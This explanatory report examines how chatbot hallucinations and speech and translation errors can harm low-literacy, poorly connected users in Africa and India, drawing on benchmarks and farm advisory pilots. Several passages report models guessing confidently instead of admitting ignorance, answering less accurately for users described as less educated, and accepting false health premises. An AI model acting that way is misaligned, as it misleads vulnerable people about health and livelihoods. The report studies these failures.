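# Hallucination and misinformation risk from general-purpose chatbots in low-connectivity, low-literacy communities

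## Who asks chatbots for advice in these communities, and how a wrong answer can do harm

Chatbots are computer programs that answer questions asked in everyday language, by text or voice. The best-known ones, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI, run on large language models, which have learned from vast amounts of text to predict the likely next word and write their answers one prediction at a time. People now ask them about sick children, failing crops, loans and government benefits. In parts of rural Africa and South Asia, the person asking may have had only a few years of school, pay a lot for mobile data and live hours from the nearest doctor. That person may have no other adviser to ask, so a good answer is worth more to them than to someone who lives near a clinic, and a bad answer is more dangerous.

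### Hallucination and misinformation

Language models produce false statements the same way they produce true ones, and the false ones read just as smoothly. A *hallucination* is a fluent statement by a language model that is false or unsupported by its sources. *Misinformation* is a broader term for false or misleading information, whether or not anyone means to deceive.

Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, gives the example of Google's AI search summaries, which in February 2025 presented an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. Google did not intend to mislead anyone. Research on misinformation usually starts from people who are biased, partisan or lying, but a language model has no such motives. Shao calls hallucination a distinct form of misinformation at the start of the essay, but something different from misinformation at the end. The essay's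 working definition of misinformation, any content that contradicts the best available evidence, is simpler to apply because it leaves out intent.

A chatbot's false answer does harm mainly when someone believes it, and it then acts like any other false rumor. A farmer may repeat it to a neighbor, who hears it from a person they trust and doesn't see the on-screen notice that chatbots make mistakes. In *The generative illusion*, Joseph, Jose and Jose (2025) worry that community health workers, who are local and have limited training, might turn to a chatbot for support and pass on its errors. This is plausible, but theirs is an opinion article without field data, so it doesn't show how often this happens. They also point out that sound advice can be useless, as when a chatbot suggests an MRI scan for a headache, which may be medically right but no help in an Indian village. That answer is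 not a hallucination, but a family that tries to follow it can still lose money and time.

### Four conditions that often occur together

Low literacy, low digital literacy, poor connectivity and reliance on a low-resource language often affect the same people. Each affects chatbot use differently, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

*Low literacy* means difficulty reading and writing everyday text. It keeps a person from reading a chatbot's typed answer, the warning printed under it, or the pesticide label that would contradict it. Adult literacy in 2024 was 88% worldwide and 69% in sub-Saharan Africa, according to UNESCO figures in the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026*. At least 739 million young people and adults lacked basic literacy that year (UNESCO data in RRI's *International Literacy Day 2026*, 2026), and two-thirds of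 them are women (UN DESA, *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world*). The number who would struggle with a chatbot's written answer is probably a good deal higher, because the literacy rate counts people who can read and write a simple sentence about their daily life (Our World in Data, 2026). It does not show whether they can follow written health instructions.

*Digital literacy* is the ability to find, use and judge information on a phone or computer. Reading well doesn't guarantee it, and a teenager who reads poorly may still be quick with a phone. Someone without digital literacy may not know how much detail to put in a question, how to look for a second opinion online, or that the friendly voice on the line is software. Among internet users in the countries that report, 76% have at least basic skills in handling information, according to the UN Statistics Division, but only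 50 countries provide comparable data on skill levels. Those countries are well connected, with a median of 92% of people online, so the 76% is a poor guide to the places where digital skills are likely to be weakest.

A *low-connectivity community* is a place where internet access is absent, intermittent, slow or expensive relative to income. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people are online and 2 billion are offline (ITU, 2026). It estimates that 32% of people in low-income countries use the internet, compared with 93% in high-income countries. Worldwide, the share is 82% in cities and 63% in rural areas. Lack of a signal explains only a small part of why people are offline, since 97% of the world's population lives within reach of at least a 3G network. Price explains more, since a basic mobile data plan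 in the least developed countries costs a median of 6.1% of average national income per person, about three times the usual affordability target of 2%.

GSMA (2026), the trade body of the mobile operators, gives a larger figure of 3.4 billion people who do not use mobile internet. It counts as users only people who go online on their own device, not those who borrow a phone. Of the 3.4 billion, 3.1 billion live in areas with mobile broadband coverage. The cheapest internet-capable handset costs the poorest fifth of people in low- and middle-income countries 44% of a month's income, and 76% in sub-Saharan Africa. Across Africa, networks cover 92% of the population and 28% use mobile internet on their own device, according to Telecompaper's *GSMA highlights 64% mobile internet usage gap in Africa* (2026). A costly or failing connection discourages those who do get online from sending a photograph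 of a diseased leaf, or from doing a second search that might have exposed a wrong answer.

A *low-resource language* is one with little digital text or recorded speech for training AI systems. A schoolteacher in the Indian state of Bihar who reads fluently and has fast internet may still get worse answers in Maithili than in English.

Women are especially likely to face several of these conditions at once. More than 40% of women aged 25 to 64 in sub-Saharan Africa cannot read, according to the statistics site Education Progress. GSMA's *810 million women still not using mobile internet* (2026) reports that women in low- and middle-income countries are 12% less likely than men to use mobile internet. A spoken answer would help a woman who cannot read, but not much if the call keeps dropping or the speech software works poorly in her language.

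### How a question reaches a chatbot

People can reach a chatbot through an app, WhatsApp, a phone line or text message, or ask someone else to do it for them. The phone lines use interactive voice response (IVR), an automated service that works on any phone without internet.

| Channel | What the user needs | What it can carry | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| App or website | A smartphone or computer, and data | Long text, speech, photographs, links to sources | Menus and settings usually assume that the user can read |
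| WhatsApp | Usually a smartphone, and data | Text, voice notes, photographs, links | Following a link costs more data and takes reading |
| Telephone line (IVR) | Any phone with a signal | Speech in both directions | No pictures or links; the caller has to remember the answer |
| SMS | Any phone with a signal | Short text: 160 Latin characters a message, 70 in most other scripts | No speech or pictures; little room for conditions and warnings |
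| Relative or health worker | Somebody willing to ask | Whatever the helper understands and repeats | Details can disappear in both directions |

Voice channels, which suit people who cannot read, depend on software that turns speech into text and back, often with a translation in between, and this software makes its own mistakes.

The Agricultural Information Exchange Platform, a two-year, $4 million Gates Foundation program for farmers in Kenya and Bihar with little schooling and few digital skills, used several of these routes. *Disrupting agricultural advisory utilizing generative AI* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2025) describes the five partnerships that built trial services for it between February 2023 and April 2025. One offered an app and a telephone line. Another developed a telephone pilot for Farmer.Chat, an existing farming chatbot from the nonprofit Digital Green. A third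 built on the company Viamo's telephone service, a fourth answered Kenyan farmers on WhatsApp, and the fifth designed its system for women farmers and the advisers who work with them.

WhatsApp, an obvious choice for such a service, will tend to reach the better-connected villagers first. Rural adults in low- and middle-income countries are 25% less likely than urban adults to use mobile internet. Those who do use it are 30% less likely to regularly use services such as instant messaging and online calls, according to Financial Nigeria's *New GSMA report identifies gaps in rural connectivity gap* (2026). A telephone line doesn't require data, but it still depends on phone ownership, which ITU puts at 57% of people aged 10 and over in low-income countries.

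That leaves many people who can only ask through someone else. This kind of use is the hardest to observe because the account and the record of the conversation belong to the helper, who may be a nephew or a nurse. The helper rewords the question, perhaps translates it, and passes on the part of the answer that seemed important. A knowledgeable helper may catch a mistake, but any helper in a hurry may leave out, for example, the advice to go to a clinic if a fever lasts. Professional helpers are also scarce. Collis and colleagues cite a 2014 government figure of one extension officer (an adviser who visits and instructs farmers) for every 1,000 farmers in Kenya.

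### General-purpose chatbots and purpose-built services

The farm services in Kenya and Bihar are *purpose-built*, meaning each does one job for one group of users, with content selected for that job. They use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches passages from a chosen document collection and the model writes its answer from them. A *general-purpose chatbot* such as ChatGPT takes any question from anyone. It may also retrieve pages by searching the web, but no agronomist or nurse has vetted them. Retrieval improves accuracy in both cases but does not eliminate hallucination, as Shao notes. The more important difference may be that the operator of a purpose-built service knows roughly who is calling and what they will ask, and can test the answers against local practice before a farmer hears them.

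Purpose-built services have far fewer users than ChatGPT. Virtual Agronomist, a farm advice service from the organization iSDA, had served more than 87,000 farmers by February 2025, and India's KissanAI had reached more than 120,000, according to Collis and colleagues. Counts of people reached also overstate use. Collis and colleagues cite a survey of more than 1,400 smallholders in Kenya, covering digital farm services of all kinds, in which only about 27% of registered users were repeat users who saw a benefit. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users by mid-2025, and OpenAI's data showed the fastest growth in lower- and middle-income countries, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) report in *How People Use ChatGPT*.

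Results for one kind of system may not hold for the other, and a popular service is not necessarily accurate. The Kenya and Bihar program surveyed more than 800 farmers and found a high average "net promoter score" of 60, on a scale from −100 to 100 that compares people who would recommend a service with people who would not. But a farmer who received a wrong answer and never found out might still recommend the service.

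Roy Chowdhury and Garimella offer unusually detailed evidence on general-purpose use. They recruited 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a website for paid online tasks, and each user shared a complete chat history. These histories contained 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026, spanning GPT-3.5 to the GPT-5 models. They used other language models to sort the conversations by purpose and topic, and checked the sorting by purpose against human judgments.

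Personal matters made up 55% to 64% of conversations in each country, well ahead of work or coursework. Health and wellness was the largest topic in India (8.0% of conversations) and Brazil (9.2%), and among the top five in Pakistan, where translation between Urdu and English came first. One of the researchers also read 400 conversations in which people shared feelings or personal circumstances, and nearly all of them included a practical request. One user listed symptoms and asked what a newly prescribed medicine does. A Nigerian user asked what to do after paying an online seller who then stopped replying.

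A wrong answer to questions like these can lose someone money or damage their health. But the people asking them were not those with the fewest alternatives. All were digitally literate enough to earn money online, two-thirds were men, and the median age ranged from 24 in Pakistan to 32 in Brazil. The sample has no breakdown by rural and urban residence, and all four countries are middle-income. It also leaves out anyone who uses Gemini or who meets AI mainly through WhatsApp's built-in assistant, which may well be easier for someone with a cheap phone. The researchers did not assess whether ChatGPT's answers were correct. These findings give good reason to think that general-purpose chatbots already serve as a first source of health advice for many people in these countries, but they don't show how a farmer with three years of schooling uses one, directly or through a grandchild.

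### From a wrong answer to damage

A hypothetical farmer calls an advice line to ask how much pesticide to mix into her sprayer. A mistake harms her only if several things happen in turn. First, the model gives a dose far above the safe one, or speech or translation software gets the product's name wrong, or both. She then accepts the answer, perhaps because the last three were right. Nobody catches the mistake, because she cannot read the label, the shopkeeper does not ask, and nobody at the service reviews the call. Finally, she sprays, and the mistake damages her crop, harms her health or wastes her money.

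The sequence can stop at any of these points, and the chance of harm depends on all of them. Two services with the same rate of wrong answers can therefore do very different amounts of harm if only one has callers with an extension officer nearby. Of the four conditions, a low-resource language mostly makes the model and the speech software more likely to err, while low literacy, weak digital skills and a poor connection make the error harder to catch.

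Advice can also lead people not to act, as when a parent hears from a chatbot that a child's fever is harmless and stays at home. A farmer may tell her neighbors the dose a chatbot gave her before she has seen what it does to her own field. Each neighbor then has to decide whether to accept the dose based on her word instead of the chatbot's answer.

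## Why models make more errors about under-represented places and in their languages

Some wrong answers come from the model itself, before speech software or a helper can change anything. Models answer questions about the United States better than questions about Nigeria, and questions in English better than questions in Yorùbá, for two reasons. The training text may hardly mention a fact, so the model never learns it. Or the model may have learned the fact from English text but fail to produce it when asked in another language. These problems need different remedies, because training a model to write better Yorùbá won't teach it a fact that it lacks in every language.

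### Why models guess rare facts

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) uses birthdays as an example of arbitrary facts, which don't follow from a pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from their name the way a person who can add can work out a new sum. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because so many texts repeat it. When the training text never gives a person's birthday, the model has no information about the correct date, but it can still produce a plausible one.

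The argument's estimate of how often this will happen is based on the number of facts that appear only once in training. A question is a *singleton* if exactly one training example answers it (replies of "I don't know" don't count). The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the total number of question-and-answer examples. The mathematician Alan Turing devised a method that uses this kind of rate to estimate how much a sample has missed. For example, a birdwatcher who has recorded 100 birds, 20 of them the only one of their species on the list, should expect about a 20% chance that the next bird belongs to a new species.

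Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already connected this idea to false statements by language models. Their result applies to *calibrated* models, whose probabilities match how often things really occur. In simplified form:

hallucination rate ≈ missing mass ≈ *S*/*N*

The *missing mass* is the probability that the next fact to come up is one that the training data never contained. If it is 20%, a calibrated model has to give about 20% of its probability to statements that were not in its training data. The model has no way to distinguish the true statements in this group from the false ones, and there are far more false ones. For example, 364 of the 365 possible dates for a person's birthday are wrong. Nearly all of that 20% therefore goes to false statements.

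Suppose a model trains on 10,000 statements of clinics' phone numbers in a rich country, and 100 of them concern a clinic that appears nowhere else in the data. The singleton rate is 1%, so about 1% of the numbers the model gives should be false. In a poorer country, where fewer websites list clinics, the count might be 3,000 out of 10,000, which raises the expected share of false numbers to about 30%. The model may well have memorized those 3,000 numbers, but they matter because they indicate how many other clinics are missing from the data.

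The formula is an approximation and depends on several assumptions. *Innovation* (2026), which restates and extends the result, notes that the error term grows with the size of the training data, and the bound becomes uninformative if the data are too large relative to the number of possible unseen statements. The simplest version also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That suits phone numbers better than a child's dose of a common medicine, which a model might infer from body weight. The theory also describes a model answering from memory, so a chatbot that searches the web or declines to answer can do better. Besides rare facts, Kalai and colleagues attribute errors to models that are badly suited to a task, such as counting the letters in a word, and to falsehoods in the training text, such as conspiracy theories.

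A model could avoid many of these errors by admitting that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right therefore averages 0.2 points by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know", so developers who train and select models for high scores favor models that guess. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, and declining would be the better choice. This second scoring rule is closer to the situation of a farmer asking about pesticide, because a wrong dose can do her much more harm than no answer.

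### Missing facts and weaker languages: the case of Nigeria

African languages make up a tiny share of the text that models learn from. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi et al., 2026) found that 53 of Wikipedia's 341 active editions in June 2025 were in African languages. Together they had less than 5% of all articles, while English alone had just over 10%. In FineWeb2, a large collection of web text for training models, African languages made up less than 0.5% of documents, even with English left out of the total. Egyptian Arabic, Moroccan Arabic and Afrikaans are among the African languages with the most text, so most languages of sub-Saharan Africa have even less than these figures suggest.

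A model that fails on a Yorùbá question about Nigeria might lack the fact or have trouble with Yorùbá. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed to separate these two causes. Native speakers and statistics experts at Obafemi Awolowo University in Nigeria wrote 100 questions about population and health statistics, such as the average number of children per woman. Each question exists in Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa, Nigerian Pidgin and English. The team asked the same questions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, for a total of 1,500 questions per model. They took the correct answers from each country's official statistics.

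Eight models took the test. Three came from American companies (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6), one from Europe (Mistral Large 3) and two from China (Qwen3 and Kimi K2.5). The other two, N-ATLaS and AfroLlama-V1, are much smaller models that developers had adapted to African languages. Claude Opus 5 also graded all the answers, including its own, and no human checked its verdicts. It accepted rounded figures and differences in wording. The average scores of the eight models were as follows, in percent:

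| Questions about | In English | In Nigerian Pidgin | In Hausa | In Igbo | In Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 20.1 | 17.5 | 15.1 | 13.2 | 11.2 |
| The UK | 49.2 | 44.9 | 35.2 | 34.2 | 27.5 |
| The US | 50.2 | 44.2 | 35.1 | 33.5 | 26.6 |

The English column shows the *knowledge effect*. When every question was in English, the models got about half of the answers right for the UK and the US but only a fifth for Nigeria. The best models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, scored 66% to 79% on the British and American questions but 28% or 29% on the Nigerian ones. No model got more than 31% on Nigeria in any language.

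The Nigeria row shows the smaller effect of language, with accuracy 9 points lower in Yorùbá than in English. The drop was 22 to 24 points on the British and American questions, which Afolabi and colleagues attribute to the model having more knowledge to lose there. In proportion, the losses were similar, with 44% fewer right answers in Yorùbá for Nigeria and the UK, and 47% fewer for the US. The comparison in points therefore understates how much language matters to a Yorùbá speaker. Missing facts are still the bigger problem, since switching from UK to Nigerian questions in English removed about 60% of the right answers.

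Individual models also varied widely around these averages. On the British and American questions, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 did almost as well in the Nigerian languages as in English, while Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 gave about two-thirds fewer correct answers. On the Nigerian questions, Mistral Large 3's accuracy fell from 17% in English to 2% in Yorùbá. The choice of model may therefore matter a great deal for a service in a low-resource language, especially if the operator is considering a cheaper one.

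In a further experiment, the models received the questions in a Nigerian language but had to answer in English. Scores should have risen if the only difficulty was writing the answers in Yorùbá or Hausa, but they changed little. The average rose by 1.9 points for Yorùbá and half a point for Pidgin, and fell by less than a point for Hausa and Igbo. Most of the answers were short figures, which are easy to write in any language, and answering in English does not help a model that lacks the figure.

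Some of the loss must arise when a model reads a Yorùbá question or tries to connect it with something it learned in English, because the same models did better when the question itself was in English. For example, all eight gave the age range of the women interviewed in Nigeria's 2024 health survey when asked in English, but only four did in Yorùbá. Changing the language of the answer did not test for this, because the question stayed in Yorùbá. Afolabi and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they conclude that a model that fails on a Nigerian fact in Yorùbá does not know the fact. Translating the question into English first might recover part of those 9 points, if the translation is good.

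The results fit the rare-fact argument, although the test did not count how often each figure appears in training text. The models' equal scores on British and American statistics also fit, even though the US is far more prominent online than the UK. Extra repetition may add little once a fact has appeared often enough, and many Nigerian figures may never reach that point.

The size of the gap is uncertain. Of the 100 Nigerian questions, 81 rely on a single source, the report of the 2024 Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey, so a model that had learned its contents could have answered most of them. The report came out in 2025, perhaps too late for some of the models' training. Afolabi and colleagues reply that the models did no better on the 2006 census, with 9.2% right, but only three questions use it. The grader also counted refusals as wrong answers, and the instructions required models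 to reply with the answer alone. A score of 20% therefore doesn't mean that the other 80% were hallucinations, and the test gives little evidence of how often a model would admit ignorance if it had the chance.

### Which local facts models lack

NaijaFacts tests official statistics, such as the national fertility rate, which few people in a village will ask a chatbot about. Models are much more accurate on other topics about Africa. Afolabi and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5 6,689 English questions covering all 54 African countries. It answered 95.8% of the culture questions and 97.7% of the politics questions correctly, but only 26.0% of the statistics questions. The culture and politics questions cover prominent facts such as capitals, leaders and landmarks. Overall scores by country ranged from 28.8% for Chad to 58.4% for Morocco, with Nigeria below the middle at 36.0%.

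Part of the difference is that models are worse with numbers in general. Afolabi and colleagues cite LocalBench, a test about counties in the United States, on which models got 56.8% of narrative questions right and under 15.5% of numerical ones. But this general weakness can't explain why models did so much better on British and American statistics than on African ones. Afolabi and colleagues attribute that gap to the African figures being mostly in the tables of PDF reports, which are public, while models learn mainly from ordinary prose. If so, a service could fix many of these errors by looking up the right table when someone asks.

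A farmer's or parent's risk of getting a wrong answer probably depends on which of these groups their questions resemble. General advice on why leaves turn yellow appears in countless texts. The price of maize at the nearest market, the closing date of a seed subsidy and the list of pesticides registered in one country are more like the statistics, because they are exact, local and often available only in an official document. This comparison is an inference, since NaijaFacts tested none of these examples, and agronomists' ratings of farm advice give more direct evidence. But it suggests that a chatbot could answer a dozen general questions well and then get wrong the local detail that a person needs to act.

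The opposite may be true for questions about everyday culture. Afri-MCQA, another 2026 test that Afolabi and colleagues discuss, asked about daily life in 15 African languages and found language to be the main obstacle. The two findings are compatible, because models have learned a lot about African food and customs from web text but can fail to retrieve it when questioned in a language they handle less well. They have learned so few official figures that the language of the question makes less difference.

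Training a model on a local language does not necessarily teach it local facts. The training data for N-ATLaS, whose developers include Nigeria's communications ministry, included roughly 200,000 examples in each of Igbo, Hausa and Yorùbá. The developers' human raters preferred its Igbo to its Yorùbá, but on the Nigerian questions it scored 6% in Igbo, 8% in Yorùbá and 12% in Hausa. Low scores are unsurprising because it has only 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), at least 30 times fewer than the largest models. A small model with excellent Igbo and few facts could still be risky to rely on for advice, because its fluency might make its guesses more convincing.

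### Health questions in African and Indian languages

Unlike national statistics, most medical knowledge applies everywhere, and English texts often repeat it. A strong model should already have learned these facts, so a gap between its scores in different languages on a medical test mainly reflects the effect of the language used.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, compared 56 models in 12 languages, four of them African, on a collection of medical tests called GlobMed-Bench. One of these, HeadQA, consists of multiple-choice questions that were originally in Spanish. The percentage of right answers for five of the models was:

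| Model | English | Swahili | Zulu | Yorùbá | Wolof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90 | 87 | 80 | 72 | 57 |
| o4-mini | 90 | 87 | 82 | 76 | 47 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 88 | 78 | 76 | 68 | 53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82 | 71 | 62 | 52 | 24 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 65 | 43 | 20 | 26 | 13 |

GPT-5 lost only about 4 points in Swahili but 33 in Wolof, which has far fewer speakers and far less text online. "African languages" is therefore too broad a category for judging whether a chatbot is safe to use. The smaller models, which appeal to services with little money because they are cheaper to run, lost the most. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than any model in the table, with 88% in both English and Swahili and 80% in Yorùbá, so a large loss in Swahili and Yorùbá is not inevitable.

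These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have narrowed the gaps. Yang and colleagues also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, although most of the models they tested did better when they reasoned at length before answering. Poor translation may explain some of the errors in Wolof. The researchers used a language model to translate the questions, and medical experts rated samples of 300 translations in Swahili and Yorùbá but not in Wolof.

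Multiple-choice answers are also much easier to grade than advice to a worried parent. Yang and colleagues therefore put 30 open-ended health questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 in six languages, including Swahili and Yorùbá. Medical experts who knew the languages graded the answers, except those in English, which a model graded. The differences between languages persisted, but 30 questions are too few to measure them well. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that their tests cover language but not regional patterns of disease. A model might do well on a translated Spanish exam and still recommend a malaria drug that the local clinic doesn't stock.

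Further training can reduce the errors models make in under-represented languages. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical questions in all 12 languages, and its average score across their tests rose from 44% to 62%, with especially large gains in the low-resource languages. This was a better result than N-ATLaS achieved on Nigerian statistics, probably partly because the training covered medical material as well as the languages, and partly because the practice questions came from the same kinds of test as the final ones. That similarity makes it harder to know how much the model would improve in ordinary conversation.

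The gap persists even when a model is given the relevant document. *AfrIFact* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in ten African languages and English. For the health part, people wrote claims about each of 93 articles from the World Health Organization's website. Models had to identify whether the article supported the claim, contradicted it or didn't contain enough information. Human translators put the articles and claims into the African languages, so the task was the same in each.

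GPT-5.2 judged 88.3% of the health claims correctly in English and an average of 82.5% in the African languages, a modest drop of about 6 points. Its lowest score was 77.4%, in Wolof. The open model Gemma 3 27B dropped further, from 79.5% to 60.7%, and several smaller models did no better than random guessing among the three labels unless given worked examples first. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell much more on claims about culture and news, from 97.5% in English to 79.6% in the African languages. But those claims came from different articles in each language, so some of the 18-point drop may reflect harder material.

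Highlighting the sentences that settled a health claim lowered GPT-5.2's score to 83.2% in English and 78.6% in the African languages. Azime and colleagues suggest that models often rely on what they learned in training instead of the evidence provided, and that highlighting makes them more cautious, so they choose "not enough information" too often. Finding the right article was a bigger problem. They rated search software on a scale from 0 to 1, with higher scores for placing relevant articles nearer the top of the results. When each search covered only health articles in its own language, the program that did best in the African languages averaged 0.42 there and scored 0.63 in English. If a chatbot that answers from vetted documents retrieves the wrong page, it may have to rely on what it learned in training.

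Indian languages show a similar pattern, although the evidence is less direct. *BHRAM-IL* (Terdalkar, Bhojani and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 openly available models, but none of the leading commercial chatbots, in Hindi, Gujarati, Marathi, Odia and English. The questions covered general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and grammar, with medicine as one of many topics. The best model, gpt-oss-120B, scored 0.44 out of 1, or 0.61 when the researchers allowed small differences in wording and accepted right answers in the wrong language. On short factual questions about medicine and health, the 14 models averaged 0.37 even with these allowances. On true-or-false statements about the same topic, they averaged 0.56, while random guessing would score about 0.50.

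Terdalkar and colleagues use "language hallucination" for a reply in a different language from the question, which happened in 29% of gpt-oss-120B's answers. Such a reply may be true, so it is not a hallucination in the usual sense, but a reply in English would be useless to a Marathi speaker who knows no English. They also included questions that make no sense, such as who is the prime minister of Gujarat, an Indian state that has a chief minister. The models scored 0.57 on these questions in English and around 0.38 in the Indian languages. The models did especially badly when a question took something false for granted. This could be serious in health advice, because a person with little schooling may ask how to use a remedy that doesn't work, and a model that accepts the premise will explain how to take it.

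BHRAM-IL also offers a small counterexample to the Nigerian result on local training. Krutrim-2, a model trained mainly on Indian languages, did slightly better than the gpt-oss and Gemma 3 models on questions about India but worse on general facts. Training on text from a region can evidently add some knowledge of it, if the text contains the right facts.

### Descriptions of the user and hard health questions

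A model might also give worse answers because of who seems to be asking. In 2024 Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) put short descriptions of invented users before test questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 tended to answer the same questions less accurately when the user was described as having less education or weaker English. These models are now several generations old, so the results are not evidence about the chatbots of late 2026, though they are a good reason to repeat the experiment. NaijaFacts did use 2026 models, but it varied the country and the language and did not describe the user. Real users also seldom state their level of schooling, so a model would have to infer it from their spelling, grammar or phrasing.

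Chatbots can give bad health advice even to fluent English speakers. In an audit published in the medical journal *BMJ Open*, researchers tested popular chatbots in February 2025 and rated 49.6% of their answers to health questions as problematic. The researchers deliberately chose difficult prompts that were likely to draw out misinformation, so this figure is not the error rate for ordinary questions, and the chatbots have changed a great deal since. The figure is more useful as a warning about leading questions, such as those that assume a false cure works. In all of these tests, the model received the question as the researchers typed it, whereas a caller's spoken question may reach it with words missing or changed.

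## Errors introduced between a spoken question and the answer

When a person phones a chatbot, several programs process the question before it reaches the language model, and more process the answer on its way back. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the five trial services in Kenya and Bihar connected these programs. In its example, a farmer in Embu County, Kenya, calls because the rains are late. She says in Swahili that she grows beans in Embu and asks when to plant them.

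### One question through five steps

Speech recognition software turns the farmer's recording into Swahili text, and translation software turns that text into English, because the services do most of their reasoning in English. The answering system classifies the question as one about beans that needs a weather forecast. It requests the forecast from an outside provider, finds planting advice for Kenyan beans in its document collection, and writes a reply. Translation software converts the reply into Swahili, a speech synthesizer reads it aloud, and she hears it five to eight seconds after asking.

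Something can go wrong at every step. The faults in this table are hypothetical:

| Step | What it produces | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Her question as Swahili text | "Beans" or "Embu" disappears or becomes another word |
| Translation into English | Her question in English | A word with two meanings gets the wrong one |
| Answering | A reply in English | The system looks up the wrong crop or county, or the model hallucinates |
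| Translation into Swahili | The reply in Swahili | A condition such as "only after steady rain" drops out |
| Speech synthesis | A recording of the reply | A number or product name is hard to make out |

A farmer who asks her question by phone cannot see the software's transcript of it. If she says "Embu" and the software writes down a different county, she cannot spot and correct the mistake as someone typing could. She would then get advice based on the other county's weather, even if every later step worked correctly.

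Collis and colleagues report two errors from Hindi, a language that this kind of software generally handles well. Some Hindi speakers pronounce the English word "mushroom" as *mushraum*. The software wrote this as the similar-sounding *machchharon*, which the translation program turned into "mosquitoes", so the system searched for the wrong subject and gave an irrelevant reply. The other error involves the word for paddy (rice in the field or husk), which people spell *dhaan* or *dhan*. Translation programs from Google and from Bhashini, the Indian government's language technology program, sometimes mistake one of these spellings for a word meaning money.

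Suppose a farmer asks how to keep paddy safe until the market opens, but the model receives a question about keeping money safe. It might give sound advice about savings accounts. That answer is not a hallucination, because it is true and the service's documents may well support it. Comparing the answer with those documents would not reveal the error.

The farmer would probably notice such an odd reply and ask again. A less obvious mix-up is more dangerous. If "beans" became "maize", she would hear a planting date that sounded like an answer to her question, and she might follow it.

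### How often speech recognition fails

The usual measure of speech recognition is the *word error rate*, which compares the software's transcript with one made by a person:

word error rate = (words replaced + words left out + words added) ÷ words spoken

The Embu farmer's question is 17 words long in Swahili. If the software gets only "Embu" wrong, the error rate is low, at 6%, but the forecast may be for the wrong place. The rate can also exceed 100% if the software adds many words the caller never said.

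Digital Green has tested speech recognition on real questions from users of its Farmer.Chat service. Chandrashekar, Singh and Pedapudi (2026), in *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts*, used 10,934 recordings that farmers and extension workers made on the service between June 2024 and February 2025. They ran the recordings through as many as ten systems. For the system with the lowest error rate in each language, they also had GPT-4o judge whether the mistakes would change the advice a farmer needed:

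| Language | System with the lowest error rate | Word error rate | Transcripts that would lead to different advice or had lost the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Google Speech-to-Text | 16.2% | 36.6% |
| Telugu | Google Speech-to-Text | 33.2% | 27.0% |
| Odia | Microsoft Azure | 35.1% | 50.2% |

Even in Hindi, GPT-4o judged that more than a third of the questions reached the next step with a serious mistake, but the researchers did not check its judgments against those of human experts. A smaller share of the Telugu questions had serious mistakes, despite a word error rate twice that of Hindi, perhaps because the Telugu questions were shorter or because GPT-4o judged the two languages differently.

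Word error rates are a poor guide to harm because they count every word equally. In the Hindi recordings, the software confused *makka* with *makai*, which both mean maize, 124 times. It also turned *gehun* (wheat) into *gaon* (village), and *ekad* (acre) into *ek* (one), which could distort a question about how much fertilizer to use. Chandrashekar and colleagues devised a measure that gives the names of crops and pests up to four times the weight of ordinary words. On this measure, Google's system fell from first to fifth place in Hindi, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first.

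Other people's voices were the most common problem with the recordings. Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate in Hindi was 53.5% when it transcribed everyone and 18.5% when the researchers kept only the main speaker's words. In villages where several people gather around one phone, a service tested only on one person in a quiet room will make more errors than its test results suggest.

Speech recognition makes more errors in most African languages. *PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 openly available speech recognition models in 39 African languages. The best had a median word error rate of 32%, or about one word in three. Whisper large-v3, a popular model from OpenAI, had a median of 98%. The test left out paid services such as Google's, which may be more accurate. It also did not measure the effect of noise, so error rates could be higher on a windy farm.

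Some of the wrong words are nearly right. The model with the 32% word error rate got only about 10% of characters wrong. Gatere (2026), in *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems*, found an even larger gap for Kikuyu, a Kenyan language also spelled Gikuyu, where the model got 43% of words wrong but less than 8% of characters when Gatere ignored spaces. Many of the word errors evidently came from misplaced spaces. A Kikuyu speaker could probably read such a transcript without much difficulty, but a translation program may not be able to.

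### Words that nobody said

Speech recognition software can also hallucinate by writing fluent text that has no basis in the recording. Whisper is prone to this because the part that writes the transcript is a language model. When the recording contains little or no speech, the model outputs phrases common in its training data, such as "thank you for watching".

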